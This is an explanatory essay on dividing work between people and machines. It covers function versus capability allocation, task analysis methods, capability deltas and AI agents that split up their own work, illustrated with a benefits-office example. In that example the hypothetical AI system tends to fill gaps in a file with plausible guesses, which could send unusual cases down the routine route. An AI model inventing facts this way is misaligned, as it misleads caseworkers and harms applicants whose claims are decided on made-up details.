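# Dividing Work Between People and Machines: Function Allocation, Capability Allocation and Who Decides

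## What is divided, and two ways to start dividing it

Function allocation is the part of system design that decides which work people will do and which machines will do. The term comes from human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with equipment, and engineers apply it to cockpits, control rooms and spacecraft. Inagaki (2018), in *機能配分* ("Function Allocation"), defines it as working out which functions the purpose requires and then deciding how people and machines will share them. Feigh and Pritchett, in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, urge designers to make this decision deliberately and early, before anyone has built the technology or its interfaces. Often nobody makes it, as when a firm buys software and its staff do whatever work the software doesn't.

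The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small example, such as the washing-up after a family dinner. Two parents, a teenager and a dishwasher are available to do it. Each of the four, including the dishwasher, is an agent, meaning anyone or anything that can be given work. Software companies use the word more narrowly, for programs that carry out long tasks by themselves.

A function is something the system must get done to reach its goal, described without saying who does it. "Clean plates by breakfast" is a function. A task is a function, or a group of functions, as a particular agent carries it out under particular conditions. Running the dishwasher overnight and scrubbing at the sink are different tasks that serve the same function. Many writers blur the two terms. Inagaki treats "function" and "task" as alternative terms, and the Usability Body of Knowledge's *Function Allocation*,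 an entry in a reference work for designers, gives "task allocation" as a second name for the whole method. This does little harm in conversation but can do a good deal in design, because a designer who puts "load the dishwasher" on a list of functions has already assigned the washing to a machine.

A capability, or ability, is what an agent can do, measured apart from any one assignment. A demand is the level of a capability that a piece of work requires. A dinner plate needs very little scrubbing, but a dish of burnt lasagne needs more than the dishwasher can do. Comparing a capability with a demand requires a common scale, which is much easier to find for scrubbing than for tact. Agents also have dispositions, which are what they tend to do when nobody is steering them. The teenager can scrub the lasagne dish but, if left alone, will let it soak for days.

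Authority is what an agent is allowed to decide or do, regardless of what it is able to do. The teenager is able to put the grandmother's crystal glasses in the dishwasher but is not allowed to. Responsibility means being answerable for an outcome. If a glass breaks, one of the parents has to explain it to the grandmother, even if the dishwasher broke it.

Dividing work also creates work. Somebody has to load the machine, notice that it has finished, and tell the others which pans are still dirty. A person washing everything alone at the sink would have none of this to do. Feigh and Pritchett call this extra work teamwork, also commonly known as coordination work, as opposed to the taskwork that the goal itself requires. They hold that each agent must be able to perform each function it receives, and also to perform all of them together, including the teamwork.

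### Starting from the demand, starting from the agent

Function allocation starts from what someone wants or requires. Somebody may want clean plates, a client may be paying for them, or a hygiene law may require them. The designer lists the functions needed, regardless of which agents are available, and then looks for an agent to fit each one. Capability allocation starts from what each agent can do and tends to do, and looks for where those abilities are best used. This can produce things nobody planned for, such as fresh bread in a family that discovers its teenager bakes well.

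Wei Liu, who teaches at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, draws almost the same contrast in *Integrated Human-Machine Intelligence* (2023), describing function allocation as "passive and caused by external demand" and capability allocation as "active and internally driven". The passage is very short, with no procedure for allocating by capability and no worked case, and Liu switches from "ability allocation" to "capability allocation" between one sentence and the next.

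Elsewhere, in the book's preface, Liu defines a function as the useful role of a lifeless thing, such as a hammer or a robot. An ability, in Liu's account, belongs to living things in pursuit of a goal, and only humans produce real abilities. A later chapter adds that capability generates intentions and functions realise them. Liu (2026), in *关于智能的思考* ("Thoughts on Intelligence"), likewise says that people have the *ability* to think and decide, while machines have the *function* of computing and executing. In this usage, the distinction between function and ability nearly matches the distinction between machine and human.

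That is hard to maintain. Suppose a program built to translate contracts turns out to write decent verse. Anyone can test how well it writes verse, find where it fails and put it to use, whether or not the program forms intentions. In *Understanding Human-Machine Intelligence*, Liu (2022) described the present relationship as mainly "function distribution", in which people guide the main direction and machines handle the fine process. But Liu also thought that machines might later guide some non-critical matters while people took on some of the rigorous processing. If the roles can shift like that, a designer has to look for capabilities in both people and machines.

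The distinction between starting externally and starting internally still holds, but the terms "passive" and "active" fit less well. A manager who notices that a clerk speaks Tamil and gives that clerk the Tamil correspondence has started from an ability, but the clerk has been no more active than before.

Outside Liu's work, "capability allocation" has no settled meaning, and human-factors methods mostly treat capability as a step within function allocation. According to *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, most of these methods allocate functions primarily by comparing what people and automation can do, as the Fitts list did in 1951, and only then account for cost, regulations and workers' health and safety. Even a method that focuses mostly on capabilities begins with a list of functions, so it leaves out any ability that matches nothing on the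 list.

Dispositions get less attention than abilities, but the Usability Body of Knowledge does include people's desire to perform a function among the factors to weigh, along with error rates, fatigue, cost and ethical issues. This is probably the closest the common methods come to Liu's "internally driven".

### An office with 1,000 applications a day

Suppose a public office decides 1,000 applications for a benefit every day. About 800 are routine: the papers are complete, the applicant has one employer and a steady address, and the rules give one answer. The other 200 are unusual. The applicant might be self-employed and earn nothing in winter, have left a partner last week, or come from a country whose civil registry burnt down. The office has caseworkers and one AI system, which can read documents, apply the rules and draft letters.

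A manager who starts from functions first lists what the office must do: establish the applicant's identity and income, decide whether they qualify, give reasons, and pay. The manager then asks who should do each. The list is less fixed than it looks. *Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) treats allocation as a concern for everyone who commissions, sponsors, designs, implements or uses a system, and in this office those people want different things. The ministry that funds the office wants quick decisions, the statute requires correct ones, applicants want reasons they can understand, and caseworkers want reliable software. The "external demand" is therefore several demands, and somebody has to reconcile them before there is a list of functions to allocate.

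A manager who starts from capabilities spends a month watching instead. The AI system reads a 40-page bank statement in seconds and stays equally accurate all day. One caseworker can get a frightened applicant to explain over the phone what the form has no box for. The manager also notices dispositions. When a file has a gap, the AI system tends to fill it with a plausible guess, although it could write to the applicant and ask. One caseworker enjoys the strange cases and lets the ordinary ones pile up. The manager then looks for where in the office each agent would do the most good and the least damage.

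Liu describes two orders of work that would both fit this office. In one, a person narrows the problem first, and the machine then works quickly and accurately within those bounds. In the other, there is too much material for a person to handle, so the machine first sorts it into a few fields and people then analyze it further. With 1,000 applications a day, the second looks more natural. But applications don't arrive marked as unusual, so telling the 200 unusual ones from the other 800 is itself a function, and a mistake there can send a difficult case down the easy route.

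### Where the two starts give different answers

Suppose the statute restricts the benefit to people who will be unable to work for at least a year. Somebody then has to forecast each applicant's recovery, and neither the caseworkers nor the AI system can do that reliably. The function list shows this forecast as an unassigned function. The manager can bring in a new agent, such as a doctor, ask the legislature for a test that somebody is able to apply, or accept a known rate of error. An inventory of abilities would not have revealed the gap, because forecasting recovery is on nobody's list of strengths. The danger is that the manager assigns the function anyway. An AI system will produce a probability for almost anything if asked, and that number can easily be mistaken for a reliable forecast.

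The best argument for starting from capabilities is that it can reveal useful abilities that no function uses. The AI system reads every application, so it could identify people who fail to qualify for this benefit but would qualify for another. The statute for this benefit does not require the office to tell them, so a manager working down the list of functions is unlikely to think of this use, while a manager who starts from capabilities will probably notice it early. But the office should not use an ability just because the system has it. The same system could perhaps be used to guess from bank statements which applicants drink, and nobody has asked the office to find that out. Somebody with the authority to do so has to decide that the office wants the result before an ability becomes a function.

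The hardest disagreement between the two approaches concerns work that a machine does better but a person must do. Suppose the AI system makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers in refusing routine claims, but the law requires a person to decide every refusal. Allocating by capability alone would give refusals to the machine. Allocating by function takes the requirement for a person into account, because it is part of what the law demands. The Usability Body of Knowledge recognises mandatory allocations to people for ethical or safety reasons, and to machines where the demands exceed human capability.

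The case for the reservation is that an office which takes away someone's rent money owes them a decision by a person whom they can question and who answers for the result. This is an argument about responsibility, so it holds even if the person makes more mistakes than the machine. The case against it is that those extra mistakes harm applicants, some of whom would surely prefer the machine. Comparing capabilities cannot settle this, but it can show how many more wrong refusals each month result from keeping a person in charge. The rule may well be worth keeping despite them, but an office that has never worked out the number cannot know whether it keeps the rule on principle or out of habit.

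### Why each start needs the other

Assigning functions without considering capabilities can produce a plan that no one can carry out. The manager can write a caseworker's name beside all 1,000 decisions, but there will be a long backlog by Wednesday. Feigh and Pritchett's requirement that agents be capable of their whole set of functions rules out such a plan, even when each assignment looks reasonable on its own.

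Considering capabilities without functions creates a different problem, because nobody can judge how a capability is "best used" without knowing what it is for. The AI system's reading speed is valuable because 1,000 people are waiting for an answer. It would have little value in an office that receives three applications a day.

The list of functions also depends on who used to do the work. Peking University HSBC Business School's *How AI Could End the Division of Labor* (2026) traces businesses' practice of dividing complex work into specialised roles to the limits of human cognition. It argues that generative AI undermines the reason for this division because it can act as both specialist and generalist. The benefits office probably has separate desks for intake, verification and decisions partly because no clerk could learn all three jobs well. If one AI system can handle an application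 from receipt to decision letter, a list of functions copied from the three desks divides the work to suit a limit that the system does not have.

However, some divisions of work exist for reasons other than how much one mind can hold. Many offices have one person enter the bank details and another approve the payment, so that stealing from the office takes two people. A designer who merges the two steps because an AI system can do both removes a protection against fraud, and may not find out for some time. Designers therefore need to explain why each boundary in the old arrangement exists before they remove it.

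Some published methods already partly combine the two starting points. *A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation* first decomposes the work into functional units, each assigned as a whole to one performer (a person, a machine or a team), and then screens the possible allocations using rules based on measures of human and machine capability. In *Flexible Human-Machine Collaboration*, Huang, She and colleagues apply a similar method to sampling on the surface of the Moon. They break up the task and analyse what people and machines can do for each unit, aiming to lay out all the feasible or desired allocations rather than find a single best one. Both methods start with the mission and consider abilities second, so they still leave out any ability that no unit of the mission requires.

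That order seems right for a benefits office. Applicants have a legal claim to a decision regardless of what the staff and software are good at, so the office should start with the demands, then review capabilities to find unused abilities and positions it no longer needs. A small firm that has just bought a general-purpose AI system, and has no statute to satisfy, could sensibly do the reverse, first finding out what the system does well and then asking whether any customer wants it.

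## Breaking the work into functions

An office that starts from demands begins with a goal, such as deciding every application correctly, promptly and with reasons. Somebody has to break that goal into functions before it can be divided between agents. Human factors has several methods for doing this, and each brings out different parts of the work. It also matters where one function ends and the next begins, because an agent that is given a piece of work also takes on the decisions within it.

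### From a goal to a list of functions

The nuclear industry has an unusually formal procedure because a regulator inspects the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the human side of a plant design under twelve headings. One heading covers functional requirements analysis, which identifies the functions the plant must perform to meet its goals, and the subsequent allocation of those functions. The first draft of the requirements is based on experience with earlier plants.

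*A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) describes how designers find the functions. Every function must yield a product, which can be material, such as steam, or information, such as a message to the grid dispatcher. Designers partition the plant into provisional functions. For each one, they try to invent suitable equipment, a split of control between people and automation, and a workable role for the people. If they fail, they partition again. They stop when every function has all three and further partitioning is no longer practical.

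In the benefits office, the products might be a confirmed identity, an income figure, a decision, a letter of reasons and a payment. Asking what each entry on the list produces is a good way to check whether it is too vague. "Consider the applicant's circumstances" produces nothing that one agent could hand to another, so it needs to be made more specific before anyone can allocate it.

Pulliam and colleagues also separate functions that the system cannot run without from functions that keep it reliable, such as an emergency power supply. In the office, a second person's approval of each payment is a reliability function. The office could still pay people without it, so a designer who lists only what is needed to make payments will leave it out.

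A system can usually be divided into functions in several ways, and Pulliam and colleagues consider none of them wrong if the result meets the objective. They are also sceptical of the advice to "keep the solutions out" until the list of functions is complete, because people can only imagine future equipment by thinking of past equipment. Designers will therefore start guessing at solutions immediately, and should keep those guesses general. For example, a parent who suspects the dishwasher will do the washing can still write "clean plates" on the list.

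It is less clear how much the breakdown into functions varies in practice. In *An exploration of function analysis and function allocation*, a study of airliner cockpits, analysts examined the moment of lift-off both from the top down and from the bottom up, and found comparable functions. That is reassuring, but lift-off is short and crews follow a strict procedure for it, so two analysts studying a benefits office would probably disagree more.

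A list of functions shows little about how people will carry them out. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Functional Requirements Analysis and Function Allocation Implementation Plan* therefore calls for more detailed task analysis of the functions people will perform by hand and the actions they will need to take to supervise the automation. The supervisory actions are easy to forget because they arise only after someone has assigned a function to a machine.

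### Goals, plans and when to stop

Hierarchical task analysis supplies much of the missing detail. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) traces the method to the 1960s, when researchers developed it for training process operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. Despite its name, the method starts with goals and only later covers activities, so an analyst can write the upper levels without saying who acts. *Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) lists function allocation as one of its uses.

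The analyst splits each goal into subgoals and describes an operation for each one: its goal, the input that triggers it, the action, and the feedback that shows success. For "establish income", the input is a complete application, the action is reading payslips and bank statements, and the feedback is that the two agree. The analyst then writes a plan, a rule for when to carry out each operation. Some plans are fixed sequences, and some require two operations at once. Others depend on what the agent finds, as in "if the applicant is self-employed, ask for a year of accounts". Whoever follows that plan has to make a decision, which requires knowing what counts as self-employed.

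An analyst could keep splitting functions forever. Annett's rule is to stop when the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost is acceptably low, though in practice both numbers may be guesses. Suppose the office misspells a name in one letter in 1,000 and a reprint costs €5. The expected cost is half a cent per application, so the analyst doesn't need to break down the typing. If the office gets the income figure wrong in one case in 20, and each error costs somebody €600 on average, the expected cost is €30 per application, and the analyst should break "establish income" down further.

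Annett draws on earlier work in systems analysis to give a statistical reason for pursuing the biggest risks first. If the errors of a system's components are uncorrelated, their variances add. Two components with typical errors of 4 and 3 units therefore produce a total error of √(16 + 9) = 5. Halving the larger error reduces the total to about 3.6, while halving the smaller one reduces it only to about 4.3.

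Annett also wants the analyst to agree the goals with designers, managers and operators before drafting anything, and to go back to them with the draft. In the benefits office, this would reveal the conflicting demands of the ministry and the applicants early.

Roth, O'Hara and colleagues, in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, a report for the NRC, list four weaknesses of traditional task analysis, including hierarchical task analysis. It concentrates on observable behaviour. It tends to describe how designers and trainers think people should work. It explains little about why some situations are hard, beyond time pressure or too many things happening at once. And it suits planned activities better than unforeseen events.

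Annett's plans partly answer the first complaint, because a rule that depends on circumstances draws attention to knowledge that an observer can't see. Whether the second complaint applies depends on where the analyst gets the information. Ashraf (2026), in *Performance Analysis Technique*, treats hierarchical task analysis as one way to examine the gap between work as imagined and work as done. An analyst who works only from the office's manual will find the instruction "write to the applicant for missing details" but won't learn that a caseworker telephones instead and hears details the form had no box for.

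### Mapping what is possible

Cognitive work analysis deals more directly with unforeseen events. It grew out of research at Risø, a Danish national laboratory, where Jens Rasmussen's group studied 29 accidents in the nuclear domain and 100 in air transport. Naikar (2011) recounts in *Cognitive Work Analysis* that human error accounted for about three quarters of them. The errors arose in unfamiliar situations for which nobody could have written a procedure. In nearly all cases, the workers could have coped if they had known the system's actual state.

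The analyst therefore describes the limits within which people must work, but doesn't prescribe the sequence of steps. Naikar sets out five groups of limits, which come from the system's purposes and resources, the activity it requires, the available strategies, the organisation of the work, and what human minds can and can't do.

If an applicant's civil registry has burnt down, a sequence of steps that includes "obtain birth certificate" stops at that step. An analysis of purposes and resources shows that the certificate was needed to prove identity, and that school records or a sworn statement might do the same. It also shows that the office could assign the search for other evidence to a different agent from the one that checks ordinary certificates.

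This is a lot of work, and Naikar concedes that the method is hard to learn and hard to perform well. The evidence that it works is also limited. Naikar and colleagues used it to design the crew of an airborne early-warning aircraft that existed only as a concept, so there was no current crew to observe. The Royal Australian Air Force adopted their design, and the analysis led to changes in the aircraft's specifications before anyone had signed a contract with the manufacturer. But Naikar says there is no empirical evidence that the resulting team is effective, or better than one that another technique would have produced.

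A benefits office probably needs both methods. Hierarchical analysis is enough for the 800 routine cases, where the steps hardly vary. The 200 unusual cases justify the extra effort of asking what each step is for.

### Grouping functions into units

Designers have to assign functions to agents in larger groups, because giving each small operation to whichever agent does it best would mean constantly passing files between agents. Naikar lists six criteria for distributing work: the agents' competencies, their access to information and means of action, the need to limit communication, the sharing of workload, safety and reliability, and compliance with rules. The designer applies these criteria singly and in combination to generate several possible arrangements, then looks for a team that can support all of them.

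The criteria conflict in the benefits office. Giving the telephone call and the income figure to the same caseworker reduces communication, because the caseworker doesn't have to write up the conversation for somebody else. Giving the income figure to the AI system instead would share the workload. Compliance requires different people to enter and approve a payment, which adds a handover.

The boundaries between functions also settle who makes which decision, sometimes without anybody noticing. Suppose the AI system establishes income and a caseworker decides eligibility, with an income limit of €1,500 a month. A self-employed gardener earns €3,000 a month for eight months of the year and nothing for the other four, and applies in January. Last month's income was zero, which is under the limit, but the average over the year is €2,000, which is over it. If the AI system reports the average,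 the caseworker will refuse the claim, correctly applying the rule to that figure. The caseworker signs the refusal, but the AI system has already made the choice that led to it, in a step that looked like arithmetic. Making "choose the period over which to count income" a separate function would give that choice to a caseworker.

### Cutting by type of case

An office can also divide a function by type of case. In an invented example, an AI system deciding eligibility is right on 94% of routine cases and 70% of unusual ones, while a caseworker is right on 90% and 88%. The example shows a common difficulty, which is that each is better at one type of case, yet their overall accuracy can be nearly equal when most cases are routine.

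| Who decides | Routine cases right (of 800) | Unusual cases right (of 200) | Total right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide everything | 720 | 176 | 896 |
| AI system decides everything | 752 | 140 | 892 |
| Split by type, with perfect sorting | 752 | 176 | 928 |
| Split by type, with 10% of each type sent the wrong way | about 749 | about 172 | about 921 |

A designer who treats "decide eligibility" as a single function would give it all to the caseworkers, because they decide four more cases correctly than the machine does. Splitting the function by type of case produces 32 more correct decisions than giving it all to the caseworkers, and reduces their load from 1,000 files a day to 200. The improvement comes entirely from the split, since neither the caseworkers nor the machine has become more accurate.

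The gain depends on someone sorting the applications, a function missing from the original list. If 10% of each type is missorted, 80 routine cases go to the caseworkers and 20 unusual ones go to the AI system. The caseworkers then have 260 files, and the office loses about seven of its 32 extra correct decisions. A routine case is 4 percentage points less likely to be decided correctly by a caseworker, whereas an unusual case is 18 points less likely to be decided correctly by the AI system. Sending one unusual case to the AI system therefore loses as many correct decisions, on average, as sending four or five routine cases to caseworkers, so whoever does the sorting should send doubtful files to the caseworkers.

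Somebody has to be responsible for the sorting. If the AI system sorts, it chooses which cases it will decide, and its tendency to fill gaps with plausible guesses will make some unusual files look routine. If caseworkers sort, they have to open all 1,000 files again, which uses up much of the time the split was meant to save. The calculation also depends on caseworkers staying at 88% when they see mostly hard cases, but they might improve with practice or get tired.

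### Handing over a task or delegating a function

Splitting work by type gives each whole case to one agent. The office could also leave a case with one agent, who delegates a function within it to another. To see the difference, suppose an air traffic controller and a machine share the work of resolving conflicts, in which aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other.

One possible design gives each whole conflict to either the controller or the machine to resolve alone. The two could interfere with each other, even if each handles its own conflict properly, when they group the aircraft differently. For example, the machine might treat conflicts as pairs of aircraft, while the controller includes a third aircraft because turning one of the pair would send it towards the third.

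When a design delegates functions, the controller remains responsible for resolving the conflict and picks a strategy, such as passing one aircraft behind another. The machine works out the details of the manoeuvre and can carry it out. This works better than handing over the whole task when the machine cooperates poorly. Handing over a whole task requires both parties to agree on where it begins and ends, and to be able to notice when their separate solutions are incompatible. Delegating only functions leaves the controller in charge of the overall plan, and the machine needs to understand much less of what the controller is doing.

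The drawback is that the controller still has to think about every conflict. Handing a conflict over to the machine completely would save more effort, if the machine could be relied on to detect the third aircraft.

Delegation would have helped the gardener. A caseworker who keeps the whole case can choose the period, ask the AI system to add up the bank statements for that period, and see how the answer changes with a different one. The office's accuracy figures don't measure how well this would work, because they cover only each agent deciding alone. A caseworker with this help might well do better than 88% on unusual cases, but the office would have to try it to find out.

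### The objection to decomposing at all

Erik Hollnagel, a researcher on safety and human-machine systems, objects that every method of function allocation imposes a decomposition or depends on one. Decomposition suits machines, which engineers build from parts, but people do not work that way. Hollnagel's best illustration is how people divide work among themselves. A parent who sees the teenager running late will pick up a towel and start drying, even though nobody has reassigned the drying.

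*A function-centred approach to joint driver-vehicle system design* applies similar reasoning to cars. It argues that growing complexity has made design by decomposition inadequate, and that human-centred design does not help because it still treats driver and vehicle as separate.

Hollnagel's alternative is function congruence. The functions that different agents hold should fit together, and the agents should be able to redistribute them as needs change. Rules for redistribution have to account for limited resources and dependencies between functions. In the office, this might mean that caseworkers and the AI system can both establish income, and that the work moves to the caseworkers when a flood closes local businesses and thousands of payslips no longer reflect current income.

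The objection works well against a list of functions that a designer draws up once and never revisits. The gardener's case went wrong because "establish income" and "decide eligibility" depended on each other in a way the list didn't show. The objection is less convincing against decomposition itself. Agents can't redistribute functions unless they can tell them apart, and Hollnagel's own example of congruence, the dynamic allocation of tasks, also requires distinct tasks. In the air traffic example, the trouble starts because the machine's boundary between one task and the next differs from the controller's.

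Some later methods keep the decomposition but add a search for dependencies. Roth, Sushereba and Militello reviewed approaches to function allocation for highly autonomous machines and found that most projects had used a single method. They recommend four activities: analysing the demands of the work, exploring ways to distribute it, examining how people and machines depend on each other in routine and unexpected conditions, and comparing the options.

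Ernst, Militello and Roth expand this into integrated cognitive analysis, which has six activities. Designers first describe the future work setting, the thinking the work will require, and the demands people will face. They use these descriptions to develop design concepts, then explore the dependencies, model and simulate the work, and compare the trade-offs. The US Army's Future Vertical Lift programme used the method to examine crews and function allocations for a reconnaissance aircraft on an attack mission. A case study like this can show that the method is workable, but not that a simpler one would have produced a worse crew.

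To examine dependencies, the benefits office would ask, at each boundary in the plan, what the agent on the other side needs to know. Asking this about the income figure would probably have revealed the gardener's problem before the first refusal.

### When an AI agent makes the cut

All these methods assume that a designer breaks up the work before it starts. Many AI agents now take a goal from the user and break up the work themselves as they go. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), mainstream programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor let a main agent split an assignment into parts and give them to sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own instructions, a restricted set of tools and a separate context window (the text it can take into account).

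The machine may choose much more than how to divide the work. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that translate physics into computer-checkable proofs. The main agent also chooses which files and background notes each sub-agent gets, and which tier of AI model does the job. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a main agent that creates sub-agents as needed and can learn from experience to divide work better. In *Orchestral AI* (2026), sub-agents can call further sub-agents, so there may be several levels of delegation between the person who set the goal and the agent that makes a particular choice.

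Designers still make this choice in some systems. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a mine's control room in which a main agent breaks up a dispatcher's question, but sends the parts to a set of specialised agents. Every answer comes with a record of which agents contributed to it. Earlier that year, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) described the division of work inside such systems as hard-coded and highly constrained, and warned that delegation involves more than breaking a task into manageable pieces.

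The usual reasons for these cuts are that sub-agents can work in parallel, specialise, and keep clutter out of the main agent's context. These reasons have little to do with who ought to make a decision, and keeping material out of the main agent's context can make the decision harder to find. In *SemaClaw* (2026), the main agent receives a sub-agent's result without the reasoning behind it. If the benefits office's AI system worked this way, a sub-agent could average the gardener's income and return "€2,000", and neither the main agent nor the caseworker would see that the income could have been counted differently.

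The office could still let the AI system divide up most of its own work. Nobody needs to approve how it splits 40 pages of bank statements. But the office itself should set the boundaries around choices that can decide a claim, such as the period for counting income, and require a record of how the system divides the work within them. It should also enforce those boundaries through the system's permissions, since an instruction may not be enough. In the proof-writing project, parallel sub-agents were supposed to edit separate sets of files, but nothing in the system enforced this convention.

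## Measuring what the work demands and what each agent can do

A list of functions shows what an office has to do, but not how hard each function is or which agents are good enough to perform it. To find out, somebody has to measure the demands of the work and the abilities of the agents in comparable terms.

### Comparing the agents with each other

The simplest approach is to ask, without using a scale, which agent is better at a piece of work, as the Fitts list did for people and machines in general. Ranz, Hummel and Sihn (2017), in *Capability-based task allocation in human-robot collaboration*, turned this question into a scoring method for factories where people and robots assemble products side by side. In an earlier survey of robot makers and the firms that install robots, 73% called choosing a suitable workstation and dividing its tasks a large or very large challenge.

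The designer first breaks the assembly into tasks, such as "pick and place water pump", and checks each one against a knock-out list of twelve human abilities and ergonomic limits. This check is enough to allocate some tasks. For example, fitting a bearing into a rear wheel goes to the robot if the worker would often have to press with the wrist at the end of its range, because the worker could do it but would gradually injure the wrist.

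For the remaining tasks, the designer rates the worker and the robot on time, extra investment and quality. On each criterion, the better agent gets 1 and the worse gets 0, or both get 0.5 if they are equal. Suppose a worker sorts mixed parts faster than the robot and needs no new equipment, but the robot makes fewer mistakes. With equal weights, the worker scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 and the robot scores 0.33, so the worker gets the task.

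These scores are quick to produce, but they don't show how large an advantage is, so being a second faster counts as much as being a minute faster. They also don't show when both agents are bad at something. In the benefits office, caseworkers might forecast an applicant's recovery better than the AI system and still be wrong half the time. To notice that, the office has to compare what each agent can do with what the work demands.

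### Comparing each agent with the demand

*Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas* (Mandischer, Usai and colleagues, 2024) does this with a scale from occupational rehabilitation. IMBA, a German method for matching people with disabilities to jobs, covers 70 main abilities, from crouching to stamina. Assessors use the same list to score what the person can do and what the job requires.

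A person's profile is a list of levels, written *c*, with one for each ability. An action has a matching list of requirements, written *r*, for the abilities it uses. The capability delta for an ability is the difference between them:

δ = r − c

A positive delta is a shortfall, and a negative delta is a reserve. If a job requires level 4 and the person has level 3, the delta is 1.

The level *c* can mean capacity or performance. Capacity is the most an agent can do, apart from any particular task. Performance is what the agent contributes in a given task, from zero up to its capacity. Mandischer and colleagues also hold that people don't have an ability while they lack the resources to use it, such as time, space or permission. A driver who could normally steer around a slowing car can't if there is too little time. Likewise, a caseworker who decides unusual cases well in an hour may decide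 them badly in ten minutes, so a test without a time limit would overstate what the office can expect.

When two agents share an action, the designer needs a rule for combining their levels. Mandischer and colleagues write the team's capability as a function *f* of the two levels, and *f* depends on the ability. If an action demands level 4, the person has level 3 and the machine has level 2, then *f* determines whether the team can meet the demand.

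| Action | Person | Machine | How the levels combine | Team | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a part | 3 | 2 | They add | 5 | −1 (succeeds) |
| Reaching for a part | 3 | 2 | The better agent sets the limit | 3 | +1 (fails) |

In lifting, the person's and machine's forces add, so the team has one level more than the task requires. The person could contribute 3 and the machine 1, or each could contribute 2. Their reaches don't add, because the machine's arm doesn't make the person's arm any longer.

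A buyer would need only a level 1 machine to help this person lift, but a level 4 machine to help with the reach, because the machine must be able to get to the part by itself. It may then use only some of that range, for example by moving the part to where the person can take it. According to Mandischer and colleagues, most abilities are like reaching in this way, so at least one agent will usually have to meet the demand alone.

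Adding levels also assumes that the steps between them are equal. Take a person at level 3 for lifting, a machine at level 2, and a 20 kg part that requires level 4. If each level is worth 5 kg, the person can lift 15 kg and the machine 10 kg, so together they can lift the part. But if the weight doubles at each level, so that level 2 is 5 kg, level 3 is 10 kg and level 4 is 20 kg, together they can lift only 15 kg, which is too little for the part even though their levels still add up to 5.

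Office work is harder to classify. Reading adds up, because two agents can read different files. Judging an unusual claim looks more like reaching, since two people who don't understand the rules on seasonal income are unlikely to understand them together. However, two assessors who make different mistakes can sometimes correct each other and do better than either alone. They can also do worse than the better assessor alone if that assessor defers too easily. The formula can represent any of these patterns but can't determine which one applies, so the office would have to measure the caseworker and the AI system working together.

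### Making up for a weak ability with a stronger one

If the team cannot reach the part, somebody could move it closer, which is how IMBA assessors commonly deal with a missing ability. Or the person could lean forward. Mandischer, Füller and colleagues (2025), in *Conjugated Capabilities*, call two abilities "conjugated" when effort can shift from one to the other in this way. They criticize their own earlier method for looking at each ability separately and therefore giving the machine a lot of work that the person could still do.

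They propose a procedure with four steps for deciding whether a person can do a task:

1. Calculate the delta for every ability that the task uses.
2. Compare the shortfalls with two tolerances, one for any single ability and one for the total. The tolerances exist because people can temporarily exceed their assessed level.
3. If the shortfalls are too large, look for a linked ability with a reserve. Lower the requirement that the person can't meet and raise the requirement on the linked ability.
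4. Recalculate, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the person passes or no further shift is possible.

Suppose the task requires level 4 in reaching and level 1 in bending the trunk, and the person has level 3 in both. The deltas are +1 and −2. Shifting one level of effort from reaching to bending lowers the reaching requirement to 3 and raises the bending requirement to 2, so the deltas become 0 and −1. The person now meets both requirements and can be given the task without the machine's help. The calculation treats one level of bending as equivalent to one level of reaching, which somebody would need to check at the actual workbench.

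To find linked abilities, Mandischer and colleagues studied the IMBA manual and human anatomy, and tried out movements. They then looked for supporting evidence in 1,040 profiles of patients at the end of rehabilitation, held by the Austrian Pension Insurance Institution. Only 476 were usable, because therapists usually treat one complaint and had often left the irrelevant abilities blank or given everything the same score. In the usable profiles, the abilities correlated at 0.52 on average, but some pairs correlated much more strongly, such as reaching forward and reaching sideways, at 0.90.

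The correlation is weak evidence for compensation. It could come from an injury that affects both abilities, or from therapists who expect the two to go together, and Mandischer and colleagues accept that it isn't enough to establish a link. It may even be evidence against compensation, because if people who reach badly also tend to bend badly, those who most need to compensate by bending are the least likely to be able to. The procedure needs evidence that people with poor reach and good trunk movement complete the task.

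Nobody has tested whether two IMBA assessors give the same person the same scores, although assessors using a closely related method agreed well. Rehabilitation experts would still have to set the tolerances, and a small change in them could decide whether someone gets a job. The analysis covers only physical abilities at a fixed workstation. It leaves out mental abilities because they affect so many others and a camera can't observe them directly. A benefits office could therefore use the reasoning but none of the data.

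### When help leaves an ability unused

Mandischer and colleagues tried out their ideas with one paraplegic participant, who worked beside a robot arm. He had to fetch a part from the limit of his reach and then screw it onto another part. An experimenter openly controlled everything the robot did.

Working alone, the participant stretched one arm far across the table while propping himself up on the other. His posture was bad, but he found the work fulfilling. Fastening the screw was nearly impossible for him because a disability in his fingers kept him from pinching it and getting it into the hole.

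The robot then helped with both tasks. It put the part where he could reach it with his arm alone, which greatly improved his posture. He disliked this because the work had become too easy. The robot also placed the screw in the hole, leaving him to operate the screwdriver. He liked that help, and said he was no longer embarrassed by losing his grip on the screw.

Both kinds of help would have passed a calculation of shortfalls, since neither left him with a demand he couldn't meet. But that calculation treats unused ability as a harmless reserve, and for him leaving it unused was a loss. Mandischer and colleagues concluded that they had divided the work wrongly, because he could still move his trunk a little, and that a person's abilities should be used as fully as possible.

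That is a lot to conclude from one man, whom they describe as relatively young and as self-sufficient as he can be. But the trial does show that an allocation can fit someone's measured abilities and still not be what they want. Liu's "internally driven" allocation would have to take his preference into account, and the only way to learn it was to ask him. His preference doesn't settle the matter, though, because years of stretching across a table might injure him, and a designer using Ranz and colleagues' knock-out list could well give the reach to the robot for that reason. Putting the part slightly beyond his arm's reach might be a reasonable compromise, since he would still lean, but less far.

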